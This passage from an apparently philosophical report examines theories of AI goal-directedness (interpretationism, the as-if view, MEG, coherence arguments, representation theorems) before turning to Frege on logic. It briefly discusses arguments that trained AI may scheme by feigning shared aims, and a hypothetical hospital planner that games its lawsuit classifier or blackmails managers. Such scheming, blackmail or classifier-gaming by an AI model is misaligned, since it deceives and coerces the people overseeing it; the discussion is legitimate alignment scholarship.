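The paperclip maximiser resembles Quinn's man but plans much more. Knowing about the man's disposition to turn on radios would be very useful for predicting his behaviour. If he also hunts for batteries, repairs broken sets and saves up to buy more radios, "he is trying to get radios turned on" sums up in a few words what would otherwise take pages to describe. By Dennett's test this is a real pattern. Quinn doesn't need to deny it, because his conclusion is about what gives someone a reason, and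 a man can try to do something he has no reason to do. Anscombe herself held that the most basic sign of wanting a thing is trying to get it.

Coherence therefore seems to be enough for a final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligibility bears on the narrower question of whether the agent sees anything good in what it pursues. Someone who requires intelligibility for every goal will rule out some combinations of intelligence and goal by definition, and will then need another word for whatever makes the machine keep buying wire. Dennett's own rule is only a default, and the paperclip maximiser has the special story he asks for in exceptions, because somebody built it to make paperclips.

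### Agent or device

Computer scientists have tried to replace the interpreter's judgement with a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the intentional stance to a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They compare two kinds of hypothesis. If the triangle is a "device", it follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. The table has 24 entries, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. If the triangle is an "agent", it has one of the balloons as its goal and tends to take the shortest route there. Both kinds of hypothesis allow for errors, and each starts with a probability of one half. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the triangle is an agent is then

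P(agent | moves) = G / (G + D)

where G is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, give to the observed moves, and D is the same for the device hypotheses.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, G was about 940 times D, which makes the probability of an agent about 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, D was hundreds of millions of times G. A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" was enough to predict its behaviour without assuming that it wanted to avoid walls. An agent doesn't have to be efficient. One triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away, and the calculation still favoured an agent because the balloon was hard to reach at all.

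Another triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the researchers considered only agents that keep the same goal throughout, a device explained the moves better than an agent did. After they added agents that occasionally change goals, an agent explained the same moves far better. Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

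The list of possible goals has much the same effect as charity about ends. The list contained only the four balloons, so a triangle whose final goal was to run in circles could never have counted as an agent. Similarly, an observer who expects only sensible goals will see a mechanism where someone who allows for more goals would see an agent with a strange one.

Under this approach, a system can also count as having a goal where some realists would say it has none. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, which can play Go at a high level without looking ahead through possible games. A mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires an internal search, so this part of the program might not qualify as one.

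### When actions have different effects

A record of past moves may not show whether a system goes left because of what lies there or because it always goes left. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a criterion that separates these cases. By this criterion, an agent is roughly a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Suppose the left-hand lever in a workshop makes paperclips and the right-hand lever makes staples, and a robot always pulls the left one. An engineer then swaps the wiring. If the robot switches to the right-hand lever, it meets the criterion, and its choice is also evidence that it is after paperclips. If it keeps pulling the left-hand lever despite having had every chance to notice the change, it was only following a habit. A lectern fails the criterion because it would stay put whatever effect that had.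 The experiment that gave animals free rewards follows the same logic.

Whether a system adapts, though, can depend on what counts as part of it. A robot with a fixed program will never change levers by itself, but its engineers might have trained it differently if the wiring had been different from the start. Someone who studies only the finished robot will say that it fails, while someone who includes the engineers and the training may say that the whole system passes.

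### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

The criterion of Kenton and colleagues gives a yes or no answer. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, aim for a matter of degree. They take from Dennett the idea that a system has a goal to the extent that the goal helps to predict its behaviour, and they compare those predictions with random guessing. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision with *n* possible actions, it is

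MEG = max over β of Σ π(*a*) × [log π_β(*a*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here π(*a*) is how often the system takes action *a*, and the sum runs over all the actions. The term π_β(*a*) is how often a model agent with utility function U would take it:

π_β(*a*) = exp(β × U(*a*)) / Σ exp(β × U(*b*))

where the sum in the denominator runs over every available action *b*. The number β says how strongly utility affects the model agent's choices. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it takes the best action more and more reliably. Among all the ways of behaving that reach a given expected utility, the model agent's is the most random (this is the "maximum entropy" in the name), so it assumes nothing about the system except a goal and a level of competence. The calculation picks the β that predicts the system best.

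Take the four plans for the roll of wire, and suppose that an unreliable agent usually chooses the best one.

| Plan | Predicted paperclips | How often the agent chooses it | Best prediction from a paperclip goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the wire | 0 | 10% | 6.9% |
| Buy a paperclip machine | 2,000 | 10% | 28.5% |
| Straighten the wire, then buy a paperclip machine | 3,000 | 70% | 57.7% |
| Buy a staple machine | 0 | 10% | 6.9% |

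With natural logarithms, this agent scores about 0.34. It loses points partly because an agent that cared about paperclips should choose the second-best plan more often than the worthless ones, and this agent does not. An agent that always chose the best plan would be perfectly predictable at a very high β, so it would score log 1 − log(1/4) = log 4, or about 1.39, the highest possible score with four actions. An agent that chose at random would score log(1/4) − log(1/4) = 0. If we measure the agent that always chose the best plan against the goal of making staples, it scores about 0.29, which is above zero because it reliably avoids the staple machine.

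That last result reflects an odd feature of the measure, which gives the same score for pursuing a goal perfectly and for frustrating it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and log 2, or about 0.69, if it always does. It would also score 0.69 if it always went away from the cheese. They say that this fits the aim of measuring how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident, and that anyone who dislikes it could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

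When the utility function is unknown, the calculation scores every function in a chosen class and keeps the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the target area from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. As the target grew, the score for the true reward fell, because a larger target is easier to reach by accident, but the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better. The best interpretation was a goal that nobody had used to produce the policy. An interpretationist has to say either that this narrower goal was the policy's real goal or that the best predictor is not always right.

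The measure also does not reliably distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect one thing only through another, the system will score at least as high for the intermediate thing. An agent that cares only about money, and can earn it only by making paperclips, will therefore score at least as high for paperclips as for money. Goal realists would look inside the agent to see whether its evaluator counts paperclips or money. An interpretationist would have to find or imagine a situation in which the agent could get money some other way.

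The scores depend heavily on which outcomes the researcher chooses to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions, by the same method that assigned an objective to a brick. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by excluding the system's own actions from the possible targets. But if the researcher leaves out what the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. They advise treating a score as evidence from the chosen variables only, so a low score does not prove that the system has no goal. They also concede to goal realists that reverse-engineering a network might reveal which variables matter to it, and might give an answer that still holds in unfamiliar situations.

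### What ChatGPT wants

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to ChatGPT in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, asking which desires make the best sense of its behaviour.

A desire to help the user explains ChatGPT's behaviour better than a desire only to predict the next word, which is often attributed to language models because their developers first trained them to do that. The desire to help explains why ChatGPT usually tries to answer questions, and why it asks for a missing detail or corrects a mistake in the user's code. People who post questions online often get jokes, insults or further questions in return, so if ChatGPT wanted only to predict the next word, we would expect it to reply that way more often. If it wanted its next word to be easy to predict, it could also write the same word over and over. The training history may explain how ChatGPT came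 to behave as it does, but for an interpretationist it doesn't determine what ChatGPT wants.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions of several leading philosophical theories of representation. That would help to answer someone who, like Fodor, wants structures inside the system to match the beliefs attributed to it, but it would not show which desires the system has.

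The main objection to interpreting ChatGPT as wanting to help is that it is playing a part. A user can ask it to write as a pirate who despises the user, and the desires that best fit the text change at once. Perhaps the helpful assistant is also a character, and the wish to help belongs to that character, just as the wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. An interpretationist can answer that the model became a pirate because the user asked, so the wish to help also predicts the change of role. This answer works only if the wish to help still predicts what the model does as the pirate. If the pirate sabotages the user's real work, the interpreter would do better to assign desires to each conversation separately and none to the model as a whole.

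The wording of a language model's replies is weak evidence in this dispute. MacDermott and colleagues note that measuring a model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would reveal little, since almost any output could count as the goal. A better test would check whether the model changes its approach when its usual methods stop producing an effect beyond the text, such as getting the user's program to run.

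## The view that a goal is a modelling stipulation

A system that carries on with a method after it has stopped working may have no goal at all. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser. It is programmed to move forward, sweep the camera around and measure the colour of the image. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at whatever looks blue and moves on. An observer would probably say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects, and might guess that it is a surgical robot that destroys cancer cells marked with a blue dye.

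Alexander then sends the robot into a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object. Destroying the projector would get rid of the blue, but the robot ignores it and shoots at the hologram every time. He also puts a lens over the camera that makes yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist, and from then on it shoots at yellow things. Finally, Alexander imagines adding a module as intelligent as a person, which learns about the robot only by watching what it does. The module might come to believe in a mission to destroy blue things and be horrified to see the robot shooting at yellow ones, but the program would run as before because the module isn't connected to the laser.

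Someone could still attribute a goal to the robot by making the goal more complicated, such as minimising whatever its current camera registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means adding terms to a formula until it passes through every known point, whether or not it predicts the next one. He thinks it was a mistake to call the robot a blue-minimiser at all. The people who commissioned it may have had that goal, but he calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

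Goal realists can agree, because the robot has no evaluator that scores outcomes. Alexander's reason is similar, since he finds nothing in the program about projectors or lenses. His contrast also suggests that some other machine might really maximise something.

The as-if view goes further and treats a goal as a modeller's device, whatever the system is like inside. In the 1950s, the economist Milton Friedman gave the example of a botanist who can predict where leaves will grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf seeks as much sunlight as it can get, although no leaf seeks anything. Interpretationists think that a good enough interpretation makes it true that a system has a goal, but on the as-if view, success only makes the model a good one. A town planner can likewise rely on the average family with 1.8 children without believing that such a family exists.

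In a comment on Alexander's post, Wei Dai describes a robot that is harder to dismiss because it plans. It represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour if it shoots at it, and has a utility function that counts every blue cell as bad. It shoots at exactly the same things as Alexander's robot. Wei Dai asks what it "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. One commenter answers that it wants as few blue cells as possible according to its own model, a goal that probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. Another questions why anyone should care, since the robot certainly doesn't. Someone who holds the as-if view would say much the same about any agent, and would add that a modeller may pick whichever answer is useful.

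### What the representation theorems prove

The best support for the as-if view comes from decision theory. Its theorems do not prove that rational agents maximise expected utility in their heads, although the textbook description of these agents sounds that way.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. They assumed that its preferences meet four conditions:

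- It can compare any two lotteries.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still prefers A when someone mixes both with the same chance of C.

They proved that if an agent meets these conditions, there is a utility function such that it always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

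The proof shows how to find the numbers. The modeller assigns utility 1 to 3,000 paperclips and utility 0 to none. To find the utility of 1,000, the modeller offers the agent a choice between 1,000 for certain and a gamble that yields either 3,000 or none, and adjusts the chance of winning until the agent doesn't mind which it gets. If that happens at one in three, the utility of 1,000 is 1/3, and the agent's choices fit a goal of maximising the expected number of paperclips. If it happens at about 58%, the utility is about 0.58, and the choices fit a goal of maximising the expected square root of the number instead. In both cases the modeller works out the utility from the agent's preferences.

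The statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem for agents that face uncertainty without known probabilities. Suppose an agent would rather win 1,000 paperclips if a supplier delivers on Monday than win them if a fair coin lands heads. A modeller can infer that the agent thinks a Monday delivery is more likely than not. From enough choices like this, and under somewhat stronger conditions, the modeller can work out a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome.

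Neither theorem concerns how the agent reaches its preferences. A system with the stored rule "build factory B if the new machine has more than a one-in-three chance of working" makes the same choices between the two factories as an agent that multiplies probabilities by numbers of paperclips. Similarly, an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit by solving an equation, although the planet does no calculation.

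Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, write that philosophers have used representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are, and to justify the rules that people's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and that people should maximise expected utility. They argue that the theorems can do neither, and that the theorems' account of beliefs and utilities is either inaccurate or uninteresting.

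A well-known pattern of choices shows how an account can be inaccurate. Many people prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000. Many of the same people prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. If getting nothing has utility 0, these preferences require

U(3,000) > 0.8 × U(4,000)

0.2 × U(4,000) > 0.25 × U(3,000)

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × U(4,000) > U(3,000), which contradicts the first, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices. If having desires required fitting such a function, these people would have no desires about money, although they plainly want it. A theorist could avoid this conclusion by stipulating that "utility" means whatever numbers fit the choices of someone who meets the conditions. Nobody could refute that definition, but we could no longer use it to find out what people want.

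The attempt to justify the rules has the same problem. A modeller may be able to describe someone's preferences with probabilities, but this doesn't show that the person's actual degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, points out that the same preferences fit degrees of belief that break those laws, unless we assume that the person maximises expected utility.

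For example, suppose we measure belief on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). An agent that thinks the new machine equally likely to work or fail has a belief of 5.5 in each outcome. These add up to 11, more than the 10 that means certainty, so they can't be probabilities. But if the agent subtracts 1 from each belief before multiplying it by the number of paperclips, factory A scores 9 × 1,000 = 9,000 and factory B scores 4.5 × 3,000 = 13,500, so the agent still builds B.

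*Realism and representations in decision theory* asks whether such alternatives describe different psychologies or the same one in different notations. The scale from 1 to 10 looks like a different notation, because it relabels every probability and then undoes the relabelling. A goal realist can therefore say that the agent really has beliefs of a certain strength and that only the numbers are conventional. But the realist can't use the theorem to find out which parts of the formula correspond to parts of the agent, and would need other evidence for that, such as the agent's code.

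### Preferences as real as electrons

Economists have argued for decades about whether to take their models literally. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, give the example of Franz, who leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks. An economist explains this by saying that Franz prefers coffee and believes he can get it there. Behaviourists about economics treat the preference and the belief as redescriptions of his behaviour. Mentalists think they are real states of Franz, just as electrons are real although nobody sees them directly.

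These behaviourists are the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008. They hold that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories which predict the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List object that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. Something may also exist even though nobody can observe it. Physicists believed in the Higgs boson before anyone had detected it, because their best theory could not be true without it.

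This removes one reason for the as-if view, since a utility function isn't unreal merely because an economist has to infer it from choices, but it doesn't show that any particular agent has one. Dietrich and List propose provisionally accepting whatever our best theory of a subject is committed to, and they deny that the best theory of human choice has to involve maximising anything. Herbert Simon, for instance, suggested that people often look for an option that is good enough and then stop. If Simon is right, Franz's desire for coffee could be real even though no single function ranks everything he might do, so goal realists don't have to believe that every agent resembles a paperclip maximiser.

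Dietrich and List don't think the mental states in economics are patterns of brain activity, and they reject attempts to replace preferences with neuroscience. Functionalists offer an alternative to identifying preferences with either behaviour or brain processes. For them, a preference is a state defined by what it does, such as leading people who prefer coffee to buy it when they believe they can. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist claims reduce to claims about which inputs would produce which outputs, so there is no sharp line between mentalists and behaviourists. If so, the dispute depends partly on whether "behaviour" means what an agent has done or everything it would do.

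The as-if view may also suit some uses of decision theory better than others. Dietrich and List report that the philosopher Samir Okasha favours a mentalist reading when decision theory explains choices and a behaviourist one when it gives advice. A consultant can warn a factory owner that her plans are inconsistent without knowing whether she has a utility function in her head, but an engineer who wants to explain why a machine keeps buying wire needs to know what is inside it.

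### A utility function for a twitching robot

If we allow any utility function, we can describe any system as a perfect maximiser. The objective that Hubinger and colleagues assigned to a brick was a simple case. The general construction also covers systems that respond to what they observe.

Suppose a system receives an observation, acts, receives another observation and so on for *T* steps. Its history is the full record, *h* = (*o₁*, *a₁*, *o₂*, *a₂*, …, *o_T*, *a_T*). Let π be the policy that the system actually follows, which gives one action for every record so far. Now define

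U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π gives at that point, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

If the system follows π, every history that can result has utility 1, so π has an expected utility of 1. The expected utility of any other policy is the probability that it never departs from π, which is at most 1. The system's own policy is therefore among the best.

A robot that only twitches can be described as a perfect maximiser. Over three steps in which it can either twitch or keep still, there are eight possible sequences of actions. If a utility function gives 1 to twitching three times and 0 to the other seven sequences, the robot scores 1. If it had a 10% chance of keeping still at each step, its expected score would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. A robot that sometimes did something more useful would therefore be a worse maximiser of this function. A robot that twitches at random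 is also a perfect maximiser if the function gives every history the same utility, because every policy is then equally good. The same is true of the blue-minimising robot if the function gives 1 to histories in which it shoots at everything that looks blue, including the holograms.

This matters because some people have used coherence arguments to predict that advanced AI will pursue goals. These arguments try to show that an agent loses out if its preferences don't fit together. Suppose an agent prefers a stapler to a hole punch, a hole punch to a tape dispenser, and a tape dispenser to a stapler. A trader could take a metre of wire for each swap until the agent had the stapler it started with and three metres less wire. A capable agent would presumably avoid this, so its preferences should be coherent and we could describe it as maximising expected utility. The worry is that such an agent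 would pursue some goal relentlessly.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects to the last step. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't imply that a system is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent might have preferred that history to every other.

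Even the trader's victim could be coherent if it cares about more than what it ends up with. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021), who writes for the research group AI Impacts, compares it to an airline passenger who pays to fly somewhere and back. The passenger returns home with less money but hasn't been cheated, because they wanted the trip. Grace suggests that the twitching robot might likewise be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about whole histories.

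Shah's argument is valid and shows that nobody can derive a goal from coherence alone. Grace thinks coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about results, whereas a robot that only twitches has no mistakes to correct. If the agent in the trading example wants wire to make paperclips, it has a reason to stop paying for swaps, and each such correction makes it a more effective paperclip maker.

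### Which utility functions should count

The obvious reply to the trivial construction is to allow only utility functions that are short or that help to predict something. The function for π fails because it contains the whole policy, so nobody could write it down without already knowing what the system does in every situation. By contrast, "it wants paperclips" lets an observer predict what the agent will do when the machine is out of stock.

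Shortness alone is not enough, however. "It wants to twitch at every moment" attributes a very short goal to the robot and predicts its behaviour perfectly, but "it twitches at every moment" is just as short and predicts just as well. The goal therefore adds no predictive power, as with Dennett's lectern.

We could instead allow only utility functions that depend on the final state of the world, not on how it came about. This excludes the twitching goal, but also some ordinary human goals. A climber who wants to reach the top of a mountain on foot would turn down a helicopter, although both ways end at the summit.

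A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* proposes a more discriminating test. A fact about the future counts as an agent's goal to the extent that its dependence on the agent's action helps explain that action. The agent with the roll of wire buys a machine partly because the number of paperclips depends on whether it does. The action itself can't be the goal, because the fact that doing something results in doing it doesn't explain why the agent does it. The trivial function, which scores only whether the system does what its policy gives, therefore fails the test. The climber's goal could pass, because it depends on a long series of choices about boots, routes and weather.

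Someone who holds the as-if view can accept any of these limits as good modelling practice but deny that it reveals a fact about the agent, because the modeller chose it. But once the modeller has chosen a limit, the result is no longer up to them. If nothing connects the robot's twitching to the number of paperclips, no choice of units or outcomes will make that number depend on the twitching. So the as-if view is most convincing when anything may count as an outcome, and less convincing once the modeller has fixed which outcomes to consider.

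### Learned habits and the hospital planner

The AI researchers Belrose and Pope apply a similar view to trained systems in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They were responding to the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme, meaning that they pretend to share people's aims while pursuing others, because far more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well. They mainly object that this argument treats every possible goal as equally likely. Their case against goal realism, which Belrose later called "an argument in the alternative", is a fallback for readers who still think that counting goals is legitimate because goals come before behaviour.

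Belrose and Pope use "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. On this view, an AI has something like a slot for its goal, and its behaviour follows from whatever is in the slot. They prefer a view they call goal reductionism, on which an AI learns many heuristics, each triggered by certain contexts, and people may or may not decide to sum up the results by saying that it has a goal. The view they reject is narrower than goal realism as this report defines it, because a goal can be a fact about how an agent works even if the agent has no slot for it.

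They doubt that training produces such slots. A system with a replaceable goal would have to use extra resources to keep information that is useless for its current task but might be useful for another. They add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable modules. But a network that developed as a whole could still have separable parts, just as animals have hearts and livers without having been assembled from separately made organs.

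Belrose and Pope then argue that even an explicit inner objective may be a poor guide to behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes *N* plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If *N* is small, the system's plans will mostly reflect what the language model tends to suggest. If *N* is huge, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They argue that in either case the system would not creatively pursue fewer lawsuits, for instance by blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery.

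Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is to clean forever, and the classifier always gives it the lowest estimate. The chance that at least one such proposal appears is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, when *N* is 10, and more than 99.99% when *N* is 10,000. The same objective therefore leads to ordinary surgery or to endless cleaning, depending on how many proposals are searched.

Goal realists can reply that the system never had the goal of avoiding lawsuits, and that only the classifier's name suggests it did. The system selects plans that score low on this classifier, and it gets better at that as *N* grows, just as the paperclip agent did better once its search could generate two-step plans. But Belrose and Pope are right that knowing the inner objective is not enough to predict what the system will do. When *N* is small, someone who knew only what the language model usually suggests would make better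 predictions than someone who knew only the classifier.

Their last objection concerns how precise a goal can be. Fodor had asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, which are usually the same things in its natural surroundings. Evolution could not favour one aim over the other, since both lead to the same meals, and Fodor took this as a reason to attack the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he should have given up the assumption that the frog has a perfectly definite aim. In their view, evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. This is a good reply to anyone who insists on perfectly definite goals, but a goal realist can let goals be a little vague, since a frog that snaps at something between flies and dots still isn't hunting for worms.

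Goal reductionism has the practical advantage of suggesting where to look for an AI's goals. If training shapes an AI to reproduce patterns in its data, people can study which goals those patterns illustrate. Belrose and Pope extend this to systems trained by rewards, because they see such training as a general form of imitation in which the system copies its own successful attempts. But those successes may include strategies that no person demonstrated or expected, so people may learn less about these systems' goals from the training data. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which patterns will become more influential in unfamiliar situations.

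### Language models and people

A reader could accept most of this for language models and still reject it for humans. A language model learns from text by many people with different aims, and may have picked up a separate habit for each kind of conversation. A person who wants to become a doctor takes the exams, turns down jobs that would get in the way and, if they fail, is still upset years later. Context-specific habits do not easily explain all this, because the contexts have so little in common.

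Psychology offers some support for treating people differently. Behaviourism once dominated the subject but lost influence, partly because it explained too little. Dietrich and List mention Noam Chomsky's argument about how children learn to talk. Children hardly ever make certain grammatical mistakes that they would make if they learned by trial and error, which suggests that something in their minds rules those mistakes out. The lever experiments with animals are more directly about goals, because they suggest that the difference between a goal and a habit is not only in the modeller's mind.

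In the discussion of Wei Dai's robot, one commenter argued that humans have a structure the robot lacks, because when asked what they really want, they can think about it or say they would like a wiser version of themselves to decide. Another commenter imagined a robot that gives a similarly thoughtful answer and then goes back to shooting at blue things. A person's answer is evidence about their goals only if the thinking behind it can change what they do.

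That condition also means the contrast with language models is not absolute. A model that produces fine-sounding statements about its aims but acts on unrelated habits resembles the talking robot. A model that revised its plans across many tasks because of its conclusions about its aims would resemble a person more closely, even if it had learned to do so from text. The objection is therefore to a general as-if view, and it allows that some machines may have only habits.

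### Systems that have behaved alike so far

The as-if view explains why the size of utility numbers is a convention, and why economists can model a company as maximising profit when no one in it makes every decision on that basis. It also explains why the same machine can have different goals in different models. A production manager might model it as minimising delay, while a safety engineer models it as trying to cause accidents to find out how bad they could be, and neither has to think the other is wrong.

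The hardest case for this view is a pair of systems that have behaved identically so far but would behave differently in new conditions. One example is the two networks trained in mazes with only red doors, where one heads for doors and the other for red things. If a modeller counts only what the networks have done, both goals describe both networks equally well, so the modeller has to say that their goals did not differ until a blue door appeared. That is unhelpful to someone choosing between the networks for a building with blue doors, because the networks already differ in how they would behave there.

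A more careful modeller would count everything the networks would do in any possible situation. Belrose and Pope take this position in a footnote, writing that an agent's goal can't change without a change in its behaviour "in some possible scenario". On this view the networks differ from the start, since they would act differently if they saw a blue door. But what a network would do is a fact about the network, whether or not anyone models it, and something inside the network must account for it. This brings the as-if view much closer to its rivals. Its defenders can still say that the networks differ in mechanism and in the resulting behaviour, and that "wants doors" and "wants red things" are merely handy labels for that difference.

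Modellers who take this line have a reason to look inside the networks, because past behaviour can't show what the networks would do in conditions that have never arisen. Similarly, Dietrich and List recommend that when two theories fit the same evidence, researchers look for new kinds of evidence that might distinguish them before concluding that there is no fact of the matter.

Alexander's robot and Wei Dai's are harder to separate, because they would fire at the same things whatever their cameras showed. Belrose and Pope would say that a difference in goals with no effect in any scenario has no practical consequences. But if an engineer corrected the prediction in Wei Dai's robot that shooting at a hologram makes the blue disappear, the robot would no longer expect to gain anything by firing at holograms. The engineer could not repair Alexander's robot this way, because it contains no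 prediction to correct, and would have to write a new rule for it. If the possible scenarios include ones in which someone edits the program, the robots do differ in what they would do. If they don't, a defender of the as-if view can say that the robots have different programs and the same goal, but an engineer who relied on that description would not know which repair to make.

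## The view that some goals bind every reasoner, as logic does

The fourth view is that some goals are binding, meaning that every sufficiently rational agent would have reason to adopt them. People who hold this view often compare such goals with the laws of logic, which seem to apply to everybody. Goal realism, interpretationism and the as-if view are instead about what makes it correct to describe a machine as trying to make paperclips. Under any of these three views, an engineer could be certain that the description is correct and still have no reason to help the machine.

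### What makes a law of logic objective

If a wire is iron, a magnet will attract it. This wire is iron, so a magnet will attract it. The rule behind this argument (from "if P then Q" and P, infer Q) has four features that people may have in mind when they call logic objective:

- It is valid whatever anyone thinks. If everyone at the wire factory rejected the rule, it would still never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.
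- It holds necessarily. Iron might not have been magnetic, but there is no way the world could have been in which both premises were true and the conclusion false.
- It applies to every subject. The same rule works for prime numbers and unpaid debts.
- It has authority over every reasoner. Anyone who believes the premises and denies the conclusion has made a mistake, whatever they happen to want.

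The German logician Gottlob Frege argued that logic is independent of opinion. Some of his contemporaries held that the laws of logic describe how people think, a view called psychologism. Evnine (2019), in *Frege on the Relations between Logic and Thought*, discusses Frege's example of the law of identity, which Frege took to mean that every object is identical with itself. Frege complained that on the psychological reading, the law would mean that people in the year 1893 cannot regard an object as different from itself. Evnine thinks the date is unfair, because a scientist who finds that gold is malleable does not mean only the gold tested so far. But even without the date, the psychological version is a claim about people, so a community of very confused people could refute it while every object remained identical with itself.

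In notes from 1897, reprinted in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege separates the laws of truth from the laws of holding something to be true. If a psychologist found that tired people accept bad arguments more often, that would be a law of the second sort, and the arguments would still be bad. Frege also compares the movements of atoms in a brain to eddies in a river. An eddy is neither true nor false and can't contradict another eddy. If thinking were only a process of that kind, nobody could think incorrectly.

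Frege believed that the authority of logic follows from its truth. Someone who wants true beliefs about falling bodies has to accept the laws of physics. The laws of logic apply to anyone who wants true beliefs on any subject, because every science aims at truth. *Frege on the Generality of Logical Laws* interprets him as saying that the logical laws are those that would appear in every finished science. On this account, logic has authority over people because they are already trying to get things right. Willert (2024), in *Frege's extrinsicism about the normativity of logic*, likewise concludes that for Frege the authority comes from a norm outside logic.

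However, logic only partly serves the aim of truth. Evnine points out that thinking logically helps people to think truly only if they start from true beliefs. Someone who believes the wire is iron when it is copper can reason perfectly and still reach a false conclusion.

Not everyone accepts that logic describes something independent of us. Steinberger (2017), in *Frege and Carnap on the normativity of logic*, contrasts Frege with his student Rudolf Carnap, whose principle of tolerance lets people adopt whatever logical rules suit their purposes. If logic were true by convention, it would be objective only in the way that the rules of chess are. W. V. Quine's *Truth by Convention* (1936) raises a difficulty for this idea. There are infinitely many logical truths, so people couldn't adopt them one at a time and would need a general convention, such as "every statement of the form 'if P then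 P' is true". But to get from that to "if it is raining, it is raining", they would have to infer a particular case from a general rule, which already takes logic. Conventions stated in advance therefore can't be the source of all logic.

Quine later disagreed with Frege, arguing that experience could lead people to revise any belief, including beliefs about logic. He mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law that either a statement or its negation is true. If he was right, the necessity of logic is less certain than it seems.

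Logicians also disagree about which laws are correct. Classical logicians infer A from "it is not the case that not-A", while intuitionists, who want a direct proof of A, do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* describes logical pluralism, on which both sides can be right because "follows from" has more than one legitimate meaning. On this view, an intuitionist has no grounds for accusing a classical logician of an error. Logic still isn't a matter of taste. If neither of two logics ever leads from truth to falsehood, but one supports more conclusions, anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer that one.

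### From a valid argument to a belief

Even when everyone agrees on the logic, it can be unclear what a reasoner should believe. Suppose an engineer believes that her wire is iron and that magnets attract iron. She holds a magnet against the wire and feels no pull. She should stop believing that the wire is iron, or perhaps check the magnet, rather than conclude that the magnet is attracting the wire. The argument is still valid, but she can learn from it only that its premises can't both be true if its conclusion is false. It doesn't help her decide which belief to give up.

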